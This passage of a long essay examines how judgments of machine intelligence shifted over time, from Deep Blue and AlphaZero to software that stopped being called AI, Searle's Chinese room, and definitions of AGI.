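Most of Deep Blue's critics agreed that it had made the moves but denied that they took intelligence. Kasparov was sure that they did, and suspected instead that a hidden grandmaster had made them, which is another way to protect a belief about what machines cannot do.

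### Did Deep Blue understand chess?

In these reactions, critics mixed four arguments that each need different evidence. They said that Deep Blue did not understand chess, that it examined far more positions than a person does, that its skill was useless for anything else, and that the intelligence belonged to its builders.

Searle had argued since 1980 that running a program can never be enough for understanding. In 1996 he said that human intelligence requires consciousness, and asked whether the computer worried about its next move. His argument predates Deep Blue and doesn't depend on how well a machine plays, so chess can't test it.

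His remark about trivial games is weaker. Every chess position has a best move in principle, but that makes chess no more trivial for a computer than for a person. Neither Deep Blue nor Kasparov could look up the best move. Deep Blue had to judge unfinished positions and sometimes judged them wrongly, as it did when it allowed the draw that Kasparov missed.

Many chess players used "understanding" to mean something that would show in a player's moves. Kasparov wrote in 1996 that computers were greedy for material because they did not understand the game, and that they might play differently if they did. The second game of the 1997 match counted against his view. Deep Blue played White in the second and sixth games, and Chabris thought that chess masters who had never seen them would take White for the grandmaster and Black for the computer.

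McCarthy proposed a harder test: chess on a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. He thought people would play it nearly as well as ordinary chess, because they divide a position into regions and consider each more or less separately. Programs like Deep Blue treated the whole board as one problem and could not have searched far ahead. The objection is fair even though he published it after the match, because he identified something that a person who understands chess can do and explained how a machine would fail at it.

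McDermott answered the complaint that Deep Blue searched "blindly" with a point much like Minsky's. He argued that any explanation of intelligence must end in steps that are not intelligent, or it has explained nothing. He imagined a grandmaster whose skill comes mostly from comparing the position with 10,000 others that he has studied. The right one "just occurs" to him, and we call it insight. If a computer did the same thing, we would be unimpressed and might call it blind, merely because we could watch it plod through all 10,000.

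### How many positions are too many?

The complaint about the number of positions also predates the match. Dreyfus made much the same point about checkers programs in 1965. When people said that grandmasters do not examine 200 million positions a second, McDermott liked to ask how they knew. They usually answered that grandmasters are not aware of doing so, which proves little, since we are unaware of most of what our brains do. McDermott agreed, though, that grandmasters probably do not search as Deep Blue did.

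Deep Blue did examine far more positions than a human player does, but nobody said how few a machine would have to examine before its play counted as intelligent. Later programs have examined far fewer than Deep Blue did.

DeepMind, Google's AI company, published a full account of its program AlphaZero in *Science* in December 2018. AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and no other knowledge of the game, and learned by playing against itself. It used a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, which took in a position and produced two things: a probability for each legal move, and an estimate of who would win. A search then used these to decide which moves to look at. At each step it followed the move with the highest value of

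average result so far + P × √N / (1 + n),

where P is the network's probability for the move, n is how often the search has already tried it, and N is how often it has visited the position. (The formula leaves out a constant.)

Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times, so √N is 10. One move has a probability of 0.4, and the search has tried it 39 times with an average result of 0.1, so its value is 0.1 + 0.4 × 10/40 = 0.2. Another move has a probability of 0.01, and the search has never tried it, so its value is 0 + 0.01 × 10/1 = 0.1. The search continues with the first move and may not try the second for a long time. After each game, DeepMind's system adjusted the network to bring its probabilities closer to the moves the search had tried most, and its estimate closer to the actual result.

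After nine hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then the leading conventional program. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 60,000, roughly a two-thousandth of Deep Blue's average. AlphaZero's more selective search is similar in spirit to what Dreyfus called zeroing in. It also revived the practice of discarding unpromising moves early, which McCarthy had regretted seeing abandoned.

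AlphaZero would not have entirely satisfied McCarthy. Evaluating a position with its network takes far more arithmetic than one of Stockfish's evaluations, so AlphaZero reduced the number of positions searched more than the amount of computing. At 60,000 positions a second, it would still examine about 11 million in three minutes, while a person would examine a hundred or so. A critic could say that it still relied on brute force, though less than before.

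That reply became harder to make in February 2024, when DeepMind described a chess program that did not search. It was a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, with 270 million adjustable numbers. The researchers took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. They then trained the network to predict these estimates, using about 15 billion examples. To play, the program rated each legal move once and chose the one with the highest rating. A typical position requires about 35 ratings, fewer than the number of positions Newell, Shaw and Simon thought a person considers.

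The program reached a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess at blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes per game. That is grandmaster level, though Lichess ratings tend to run higher than official ones. Its rating against other programs was only about 2300. Its only input was the current position, so it could not detect when it was repeating earlier ones, and it sometimes made aimless moves when it was completely winning. In some of these winning positions, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the program's best moves so that it would finish the game.

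The program still depended on search, which Stockfish had done in advance to prepare the examples. But a grandmaster's intuition also comes from years of calculation, by the player and by others, and the grandmaster is not considered less intelligent for it. The program also could not have memorised its answers, since most positions after the opening are new.

In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, with its search switched off. In positions with one clear best line, they could read the player's second move from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy before it had made its first. So the network seems to have learned to look ahead a little without anyone programming it to. Other researchers found that they could read familiar ideas, such as threats and king safety, from AlphaZero's network. A DeepMind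 team then extracted some of its less familiar ideas and showed examples to four grandmasters, who afterwards did better on test positions of the same kind. If grandmasters can learn about chess from a program, it is hard to maintain that the program has no understanding of chess, except in Searle's sense of the word.

The brute-force argument has therefore failed as a general claim about machine chess. It was true of Deep Blue and may still explain why people learned so little from that machine, but it does not justify denying intelligence to every machine that plays well.

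### Were the builders the intelligent ones?

After the match, a columnist for Westword wrote that "Deep Blue does exactly what it's told to do by its human handlers." The computer scientist Tony Hoare later made a more careful version of this argument in *King toppled by knights in the quest for computing holy grail* (2003), a review of Hsu's book. He concluded from the book that the match was a narrow victory of one human team over another, and that both teams had used computers to prepare.

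Samuel had already used this argument in Minsky's time, long before 1997. It is right about some of the moves. Human grandmasters had chosen the knight sacrifice in the last game, and they deserve the credit for it. Joel Benjamin's work is a more typical case. *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), a *New York Times* article, describes how he noticed that Deep Blue exchanged pawns too early whenever the exchange would open a line for its rook. The programmers taught it to value the rook's placement before the line was open. Benjamin supplied this judgment without knowing the positions in which the machine would use it.

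If all of Deep Blue's chess ability was in its builders, it is hard to say which of them had it, because none of them could have beaten Kasparov and Hsu could barely play. A student's ability does not belong to the teacher merely because the student learned it from them, and the same reasoning applies to Deep Blue and its builders.

AlphaZero makes the argument even harder to defend, because its builders gave it no openings, list of features or values for the pieces. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, objected in 2018 that it had not started from nothing, because people had designed its search and chosen a network suited to board games. He was right, but people also start life with a brain they did not design, and the builders' skill at designing a learner does not explain AlphaZero's skill at chess.

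### Moravec's paradox and the failure of chess as a proxy

The objection that Deep Blue's skill did not transfer is the best of the four. Newell, Shaw and Simon had expected a successful chess machine to reach the core of human intellect, and Hofstadter had expected it to need general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that both were wrong. Airlines did not end up using its chess chips to schedule their planes. Schaeffer, whose program Chinook had mastered checkers, wrote in 2017 that such projects had produced a series of idiots savants, and that Deep Blue had little lasting influence on AI.

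Some people had reason to expect this before the match. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to get computers to perform like adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained this difference, now called Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made the machinery so good that we don't notice it working. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it impresses us because we do it slowly and badly. Jaron Lanier made a similar point about chess in *Why the Deep Blues?*. He thought it fascinates people precisely because they are bad at it.

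The paradox explains how a proxy task can work for people and fail for machines. Human chess players can already see the pieces, follow an explanation of the rules and notice danger around them, so a tournament doesn't test these abilities and measures only the skill a player has beyond them. Engineers building a chess machine have no reason to give it abilities that the tournament doesn't test. Deep Blue, for example, needed a person to sit opposite Kasparov and move its pieces.

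Anyone who had said in 1988 that skill at chess indicates wider ability only in people could say it again after Deep Blue's win in 1997 without contradicting themselves. Hofstadter could not, because he had earlier taken a different view, but he had admitted his mistake.

AlphaZero transferred somewhat better, since the same learning method mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, although each game needed a separately trained network. Moravec's examples have also become dated. Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, quotes a recent interview in which Kasparov listed walking, recognising a face and picking up an object as things that toddlers do easily but that are extraordinarily difficult to automate, yet phones have recognised their owners' faces for years. Moravec's paradox means that our sense of what is difficult is a poor guide to what will be difficult for machines,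 not that machines can never do these tasks.

### Whether the critics changed their minds again

Kasparov thought less of Deep Blue as he learned more about it. In a 2017 Conversations with Tyler interview, *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*, he called it "anything but intelligent", though he allowed that one could call it intelligent by its output. In May 2018, he said it was as intelligent as an alarm clock (Fortune, 2018). But that December, in an editorial that *Science* published alongside the AlphaZero paper, he argued that chess was still useful for studying cognition and credited AlphaZero with a superior understanding of the game.

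His judgments fit Turing's account better than Tesler's rule, which they plainly contradict. He lost respect for Deep Blue when he could explain its moves, and he saw understanding in AlphaZero, whose moves nobody could fully explain. But he may simply have been responding to a difference between the machines, rather than to whether their moves could be explained. AlphaZero had worked out for itself which positions were good, and Deep Blue had not.

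Searle, who died in 2025, had no reason to reconsider, since his objection applied to any program. Hofstadter did reconsider, because of language models rather than chess. In 1996 he had said that he would feel it was a terrible thing if a computer ever produced music or literature of artistic quality. In 2023, after using the new models, he said in an interview that his core beliefs about minds and machines were collapsing and that the systems frightened him. This time he kept the standard he had set instead of looking for a harder one.

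## AI techniques that became ordinary software

Most AI techniques stopped being called AI with little public notice. IBM's 1997 denial that Deep Blue used AI was an exception, because the match was front-page news. By 2000, computers were solving integrals for students, reading cheques for banks and assigning gates for airlines. All three applications relied at least partly on work from AI laboratories, but few users would have said they were using AI.

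### Symbolic integration

Differentiation follows fixed rules, but to do the reverse, integration, students often have to guess a substitution that will make the problem simpler. James Slagle, a doctoral student of Minsky's at MIT, wrote a program that made such guesses and described it in his thesis, *A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus* (Slagle, 1961). He called the program SAINT, for Symbolic Automatic Integrator, and rated it about level with a good freshman. It solved 84 of 86 problems, 54 of which came from MIT's final examinations, in about two minutes each.

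SAINT first compared a problem with a table of 26 standard integrals. If none matched, it made any changes that were sure to help, such as splitting a sum into parts. Then it tried substitutions that might or might not help. One of its problems was

∫ x⁴/(1 − x²)^(5/2) dx

1. The expression 1 − x² suggests the substitution x = sin y, which turns the problem into ∫ tan⁴y dy.
2. The substitution z = tan y turns this into ∫ z⁴/(1 + z²) dz.
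3. Division gives ∫ (z² − 1 + 1/(1 + z²)) dz, which splits into three integrals from the table.
4. The answer is z³/3 − z + arctan z, where z is x/√(1 − x²).

At the second step SAINT could also have substituted z = tan(y/2), which leads to the much more complicated 32z⁴/((1 + z²)(1 − z²)⁴). Like the Logic Theorist, SAINT used heuristic search. It kept a list of such alternatives and worked on the one that looked easiest, judging mainly by how deeply the functions were nested.

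Less than ten years after SAINT, calculation had replaced much of the guessing in symbolic integration. Moses's *Symbolic Integration* described a successor to SAINT called SIN, which solved most of the same problems in under a second and could handle integrals nearly as hard as those in the larger published tables. SIN usually recognised the type of problem and went straight to a suitable method. At the end of the 1960s the mathematician Robert Risch found a procedure that, for a large class of functions, either finds the integral or proves that no formula of the usual kind exists.

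Moses then helped design Macsyma, a general system for algebra and calculus. Maxima's *History of Macsyma* dates the core design to July 1968 and the first coding to a year later. Moses (2012) recalls in *Macsyma* that the US military's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) funded the system and that researchers elsewhere could use it over the agency's computer network. Fateman, one of Macsyma's programmers, wrote that newer systems such as Maple had often adopted the same approaches and algorithms. Universities and engineers bought those systems as mathematical software.

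Nobody can say exactly when symbolic integration stopped being considered AI. Computer algebra specialists held their own conference in 1966, and when MIT's AI researchers left Project MAC in 1970 to form a separate laboratory, the Macsyma group stayed behind. But *The Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* still had an article on Macsyma in 1982, and Minsky later called SAINT his favourite early achievement of the field, in a remark reprinted in the Chess Programming Wiki's *James R. Slagle*. The label on the software changed, but universities still set integration problems in examinations and consider students who solve them able.

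### Reading and listening

Machines that read print are older than the term "artificial intelligence". In the 1950s the engineer David Shepard sold them through the Intelligent Machines Research Corporation, whose customers included *Reader's Digest*. Early machines compared each character with stored patterns, a method that works when all the type looks alike but fails on handwriting, because two people's 4s may have little ink in the same places.

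Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs used a neural network to read handwritten digits. It moved small filters, five pixels square, across the image of a digit. Each filter responded to a feature, such as an edge at a certain angle, wherever it appeared. Later layers combined these features into larger shapes, and the last layer gave a score to each of the ten digits. The network learned its filters from examples. The researchers showed it 60,000 labelled digits and adjusted it a little after each mistake, until it misread fewer than 1% of digits it had never seen. From 1996 banks used such networks to read millions of cheques a day.

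Hofstadter once called "What is the letter 'a'?" the central problem of AI. He wanted a program that could recognise an "a" in any typeface a designer might invent, and he thought this would take much of what makes people intelligent. Bank cheque readers fell far short of this, so a person could regard cheque reading as solved and Hofstadter's problem as open without changing their standards.

In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs argued, in a letter to an acoustics journal, that machines would remain very limited at speech recognition unless they understood what they heard about as well as a native speaker. On that view, a machine that took dictation well would be showing that it understood language.

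The method that succeeded did not need such understanding. In the 1970s James Baker at Carnegie Mellon and Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM treated recognition as a problem in probability. Their programs looked for the words with the highest value of

P(words) × P(sound, given those words).

Suppose a speech recognition program has to decide whether a recording says "recognise speech" or "wreck a nice beach". The sound fits "wreck a nice beach" slightly better, with a probability of 0.003 against 0.002. But "recognise speech" is far more common in ordinary text, with a probability of, say, one in a million against one in a billion. Multiplying the two probabilities for each phrase gives 2 × 10⁻⁹ for "recognise speech" and 3 × 10⁻¹² for "wreck a nice beach", so the program chooses "recognise speech", which scores nearly 700 times higher. The program can estimate both kinds of probability from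 large collections of recordings and text, without any information about what the words mean.

In 1997 Dragon Systems, which Baker had founded with his wife Janet, began selling a program that took continuous dictation on an ordinary personal computer. The program made many mistakes but was still useful, and Pierce had been wrong about what useful dictation would require. People who had shared his view now had good reason to stop treating dictation as a sign that a machine understands.

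Speech recognition and handwriting recognition were still called AI in the 1990s, later than the usual story suggests. In 1994 the US Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* listed speech recognition as an area of AI. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a master's thesis at MIT, counted handwriting recognition as an AI technology.

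### DART and the thirty years of funding

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States had to move an army to Saudi Arabia. Military planners worked from very long lists of units and cargo, each with an origin, a destination and a date. A change to one entry could make hundreds of others impossible. The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART, let planners edit the list on a workstation and simulated shipment on the available ships and aircraft to show what would arrive late. Planners could correct the plan and try again within minutes, while older systems had taken hours or days.

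DART came out of a planning programme run by ARPA and the Air Force's Rome Laboratory. Phillips credits it to Ascent Technology, which Patrick Winston, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, had founded with three colleagues. She writes that they spent ten weeks on DART, travelling every week from Cambridge to an air base near St Louis. Her source was Winston, who also supervised her thesis. But other contractors, notably BBN and ISX, did much of the work.

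People often say that DART repaid everything the US military had ever spent on AI research. The earliest version in print seems to be in the Commerce Department's assessment, according to which DART "reportedly" more than offset all the money ARPA had put into AI over 30 years. The sentence names no source and gives no figure for the savings. Two years later, Tate's *Smart Planning* (1996), the introduction to a volume of papers from the planning programme, cited the assessment but left out "reportedly" and extended the claim from ARPA's money to all US government investment in AI. The standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig then attributed the claim to DARPA itself. Somebody at the agency may well have said it, but these versions rest on each other or on an unnamed source, and none shows a calculation.

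The claim that DART repaid ARPA's investment in AI research is hard to believe without a calculation of what it saved. According to the assessment, the Defense Department spent about $125 million a year on AI research between 1989 and 1994, or some $700 million in total, though not all of it through ARPA. Calculating DART's savings would require an estimate of what the deployment would have cost without it. The assessment also says that DART scheduled the movement from Europe, which was only part of the deployment. According to Tate, the planning programme cost about $66 million over nine years. DART could have been an excellent investment even if it had repaid only that amount.

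Grosz and Davis (1994), in *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems*, credit AI research with "major contributions" to DART, but a good deal of DART's value came from a modern database, a clear display and a fast simulator. DART probably had a similar makeup to an earlier Ascent product that assigned gates for Continental Airlines. Phillips describes that product as a small expert system, meaning a program that applies rules taken from human experts, plus a huge amount of work connecting it to other software.

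DART is a poor example of an AI success that people stopped calling AI. AI researchers advertised it as AI from the start, and AAU, an association of American research universities, still calls it an AI tool.

### McCorduck's "odd paradox"

McCorduck described an "odd paradox" in which other AI programs, once they proved useful, became ordinary tools in the fields that used them. This left AI researchers with the problems that nobody could yet solve.

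AI's reputation suffers because people stop counting solved problems as AI. Suppose the field begins with ten problems and solves six, which become computer algebra, document processing, logistics and other ordinary software. A journalist who then visits an AI laboratory finds only the four unsolved problems and reports that the field has made no progress, and would report the same if researchers had solved nine.

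The claim that AI had failed was common around the turn of the century. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, a typical example, compares old forecasts with the machines of its day and concludes that thinking computers are far off. One of those forecasts is Minsky's from 1967, that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation". McCorduck's paradox does not answer this article, because Minsky and Simon did promise too much, and a field can miss its forecasts by decades even if it has many hidden successes.

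In Kahn's March 2002 *Wired* article, Brooks called it a stupid myth that AI had failed. He said that people used AI all day without noticing, in systems such as the software that picks a gate for an arriving plane. In October 2005, John Markoff reported in the *New York Times* on a revival of the field and wrote that, at its low point, some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers". The philosopher Nick Bostrom told CNN in 2006 that a lot of advanced AI had filtered into general use without the label, because people stop calling something AI once it is useful and common enough.

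These statements give different reasons why AI techniques are not called AI. Brooks thought that people did not notice the AI around them. Markoff's computer scientists knew they were doing AI but preferred not to say so. Bostrom's explanation requires only that the techniques become familiar.

### Why the name disappeared

In the 1990s, the main reason companies stopped calling their products AI was commercial. Phillips studied the AI companies of the 1980s, most of which sold expert systems or the special computers to run them. In 1986, forecasts of the AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, while revenues were around $400 million. The products were hard to install and often used a programming language that few corporate departments knew, so customers put very few of the systems they built to real use. Investors learned to avoid the words "artificial intelligence", and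 companies with similar technology began to sell it as "knowledge management" or "customer relationship management".

Their caution was reasonable, since the Commerce Department found that four leading AI vendors lost $106 million on revenues of $473 million between 1988 and 1993, even though most of the largest American companies were using AI in some form. Phillips's title attributes AI's missing successes to a naming habit, but much of her thesis is about products that did not work well enough to sell.

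Some AI successes seem not to have been counted as AI. Phillips classes i2 Technologies, whose founder came from the AI laboratory of Texas Instruments, as a modern expert-systems company, but i2 called itself a leader in supply chain management. Its 1998 revenues were $362 million, not far short of her figure for the entire AI industry a decade earlier. The investment banker William Janeway anticipated this in 1983, when he told a conference at MIT that the parts of AI worth financing might be those that "by definition no longer are Artificial Intelligence".

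Researchers who expected funding committees to dislike the name "AI" had reason to avoid it, whatever either group believed about the mind. In Britain, a government-commissioned report by the mathematician James Lighthill criticised AI so severely in 1973 that the main funding body cut its support. Public money returned ten years later through the Alvey Programme. The programme's research areas, as listed by Phillips, included "Knowledge-Based Systems" and "Speech Technology", but nothing called AI.

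In other cases, the label "AI" was never clearly right. The probability models in speech recognition came from mathematicians and communications engineers. George Dantzig developed linear programming, the basis of much scheduling software, while working on planning for the US Air Force in 1947, before AI was a field. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) notes that some people working on machine intelligence did not consider themselves AI researchers. Operations researchers who call a scheduling program operations research may be claiming their own work rather than denying AI credit.

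Long lists of hidden AI successes can give AI research too much credit, as a U.S. Commerce Department assessment does. It lists spell-checkers, chess programs, windows on a screen, spreadsheets and e-mail as direct results of AI research in the 1960s and 1970s. Including spell-checkers is reasonable, since an early one came from Stanford's AI laboratory. But Dan Bricklin thought of the electronic spreadsheet as a business student who was tired of recalculating tables, and e-mail began as a way to leave messages for other users of a shared computer. AI laboratories employed many of the best programmers in the country, who also built things that had nothing to do with intelligence.

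A technique can sensibly be counted as AI if it grew out of an attempt to make machines do something that seemed to need thought. Symbolic integration clearly qualifies, because Slagle's thesis was an AI project and Macsyma's builders learned from it. The cheque reader does too. Speech recognition qualifies as a goal, but the method that succeeded came largely from outside AI. DART is partly AI and partly good engineering.

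### The name comes back

In the early 1990s, claiming to use AI made it harder for a company to find investors, but companies now have a commercial reason to make the claim. In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups that were generally described as AI companies and found no evidence that AI mattered to the business of about 40% of them. It also found that companies with the label tended to raise more money. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers for claiming to use AI in ways they did not.

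Software for military planning, DART's own field, is now also described as AI. The arms company BAE Systems advertises software for planning air missions as a decision aid backed by "human-centered artificial intelligence". MIT News' *Artificial intelligence enhances air mobility planning* describes tools that predict, among other things, how long an aircraft will need on the ground to unload its cargo. The older terms are still in use too. When MIT's Lincoln Laboratory improved the software that schedules crews for C-17 transport planes, an engineer there, whose group had "AI" in its name, told MIT AeroAstro that the old version had lacked "the brains of optimization algorithms".

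This part of the AI effect has largely reversed for new products. Hardly anyone has gone back to calling a pocket calculator or an integration program AI, but a company that sells speech recognition today will certainly call it AI, as will many companies whose products have much weaker claims to the name. The speed of the change suggests that use of the label had always depended on money and reputation, regardless of what people thought of the machines. Because the name now covers so much, people who mean the field's original ambition increasingly use a narrower term, artificial general intelligence.

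## Strong and weak, narrow and general: the words that set the bar

Before the term "artificial general intelligence" caught on, many people called the same ambition "strong AI". The philosopher John Searle had introduced that term in 1980 with a different meaning. His article *Minds, Brains, and Programs* defines weak AI as the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, because a psychologist can write a theory as a program and see what it does. Strong AI is the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things, and that its program also explains how people understand them. Searle had no objection to weak AI, but he thought strong AI was false, however well the computer performed.

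### The Chinese room

Searle's main examples were the story-understanding programs of Roger Schank's group at Yale. These relied on scripts, which list what normally happens in a familiar situation. In a restaurant, for instance, a customer sits down, orders, eats, pays and leaves. In one of Searle's stories, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Most people will say no if asked whether the man ate the hamburger, though the story doesn't mention it. Schank's programs could answer such questions by comparing the story with the script. According to Searle, supporters of strong AI concluded that the machine understood the story.

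He replied with a thought experiment.

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, is alone in a room with a batch of Chinese writing.
2. People outside pass in a second batch and then a third, with rules in English for connecting the symbols in one batch to those in another. He can recognise the symbols only by their shapes.
3. The rules also tell him which symbols to pass out in response to the third batch.
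4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules a program, and the symbols he passes out answers.
5. The rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that his answers look like a native speaker's.

Searle also answers questions about stories in English. To the people outside, his answers in both languages are equally good, but he understands only the English stories. Since he has done everything that a computer running Schank's program does, he concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. He added that the argument would apply to any program, not just Schank's. He still believed that machines could think, because he regarded the brain as a machine. He allowed that an artificial machine with the same causal powers might think too, though not merely because it ran the right program.

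The best-known objection, which Searle called the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a larger system, which includes the rules and the paper, and that this system understands Chinese. The man needn't understand Chinese himself, just as a single brain cell needn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise all the rules and symbols and do the work in his head. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

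This answer is less decisive than it looks, because defenders of the systems reply never claimed that the man would understand. They can say that the memorised rules form a second system, which uses his brain but whose understanding he does not share. Searle found this absurd. He argued that the man knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the supposed second system knows only which symbols follow which. His opponents reply that he is assuming what he needs to prove, and that nobody has reliable intuitions about a man who has memorised a library of rules.

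Whether or not Searle is right, no behaviour could meet his standard, because his argument starts by granting that the machine's answers are as good as a person's. The standard therefore doesn't change when machines improve, and Searle could apply it unchanged to Deep Blue in 1996. But for the same reason, it can't be used to predict what machines will be able to do. Someone who cites the Chinese room to show that a computer could never do a lawyer's job has misread it. And someone who first demanded good chess, then good conversation, and turned to Searle only after machines had managed both has changed their own standard.

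### How "strong AI" changed its meaning

Programmers soon used "strong AI" to mean a level of ability. The Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang, describes the "strong AI problem" as the synthesis of a human-level intelligence. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for machines that match or exceed human intelligence. Russell and Norvig's textbook now notes this shift in meaning.

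The two meanings of "strong AI" are independent. The man in the Chinese room has human-level ability in written Chinese but does not understand it, and a toddler understands a good deal but cannot do an adult's job. A machine that did every job as well as people would be strong AI in Kurzweil's sense, but it would not refute Searle's argument.

The meaning of "weak AI" has also changed, and many people now use the term for any program that does only one thing. Deep Blue is a standard example, but it hardly fits Searle's definition, since its builders were not using it to study the mind.

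### AI-complete problems

The Jargon File mentions strong AI in its entry for "AI-complete", a term that Fanya Montalvo coined in the 1980s by analogy with "NP-complete". The entry's examples are human-level vision and language understanding. Mathematicians have proved that a fast method for any one NP-complete problem would yield a fast method for all the others. In his 1987 doctoral thesis, Erik Mueller called daydreaming another AI-complete problem and likewise claimed that solving any one AI-complete problem would solve the rest.

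Nobody has proved anything like this about AI problems, most of which have no mathematical definition. Calling a task AI-complete means predicting that no machine will do it without general intelligence. Hofstadter made the same prediction about chess, which is an easier task.

In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel considered the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy who finds his toy box. To translate it into French, a translator has to know that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought no program could work this out without an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge about the world, and that trying to give it that knowledge was hopeless.

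Language models now translate such sentences easily. Anyone who considered translation AI-complete must therefore either accept that these models are generally intelligent or admit that translation was not AI-complete, and both responses are consistent. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, chooses the first. As Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, he calls language an "AGI-complete" task because a model that has mastered it can attempt an open-ended range of others. This isn't true of people, since some patients with brain damage lose language but can still do mathematics or play chess.

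The second response also has some support. The translation programs that Google and others introduced around 2016 were useful to millions of people but could do little besides translate. They made more mistakes than today's models, however, so Bar-Hillel may have been right that the hardest sentences require broad knowledge. He was wrong to assume that somebody would have to write all that knowledge down.

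### Is "narrow" an insult?

Kurzweil's book also helped to popularise "narrow AI", which he defined as AI that performs a specific useful function that once required human intelligence, and does so at least as well as people do. In this sense, "narrow" means only that the machine's ability does not extend beyond the task, and does not diminish its success at it. The term accurately described Deep Blue, which played chess but could not have played draughts.

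The word "narrow" understates what a machine has done when people use it to suggest that the machine didn't really do the task, or when they apply it to a system that isn't narrow. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) describes ChatGPT as proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. Engineers do first train such a model that way, but the description doesn't capture what the model can do. Natural selection also favored a single result, leaving descendants, yet people have many skills. A model that drafts contracts, writes software and proves theorems is not narrow, even if it has many defects.

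Agüera y Arcas separates generality from level of ability. He says a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. A system that can attempt almost anything but does much of it badly is hard to place on a single scale from "narrow" to "human-level".

### Where "AGI" came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". His examples included running a mine or a factory, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. Such systems would not have to resemble the brain or be conscious.

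Few people noticed an earlier use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). In about 2002, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently suggested it to his former employer, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, as the title for a book Goertzel was editing with Cassio Pennachin. When the book came out in 2007, its editors loosely defined AGI as systems that have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems they didn't know about when they were built.

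In the same year, Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the unqualified term "intelligence" as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also gave a formula for it.

The term AGI restored AI's original bar more than it raised it. Simon and Minsky had been promising machines with general abilities since the 1950s, but a new term was necessary because "AI" had come to cover route planners and cheque readers. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* instead treats the term as a product of the AI effect, saying that machines kept clearing the bar and people kept raising it, then called the higher bar "AGI". The timing seems to fit, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov six months before Gubrud presented his paper, but Gubrud was worried about an arms race and Goertzel wanted to revive an old goal. Goertzel told Musser that in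 the 1990s people thought you were "a nutcase" if you talked about building real thinking machines.

### Levels of AGI

None of these definitions specifies how good a machine must be, or at how many things. In November 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and other Google DeepMind researchers tried to fix this in the paper *Levels of AGI*. They rated performance and generality separately, comparing systems with adults who have the relevant skill. They considered only what a system can do, not how it does it, and so set Searle's question aside.

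| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example in 2023 | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | at least the median skilled adult | Siri | none |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile | grammar checkers | none |
| Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none |
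| Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaZero | none |

Level zero, "No AI", came below these, with a calculator as its example. A calculator is better than everyone at arithmetic, so by the table's standard it belongs in the same row as AlphaZero. The table was a careful attempt to stop the bar from moving, but it still excluded arithmetic from AI, as the AI effect had.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that the DeepMind researchers thought most earlier ideas of AGI corresponded to the "Competent" level. The paper then takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checks it against five families of definitions. Only the purely performance-based family supported the claim. Three others did not, and the economic family was inconclusive without evidence that machines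 were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are disputable and partly out of date. But they show how two people can agree on everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### A contract that turned on the word

For several years, a lot of money depended on the definition of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the story from 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technology. Microsoft's commercial rights were to lapse once OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

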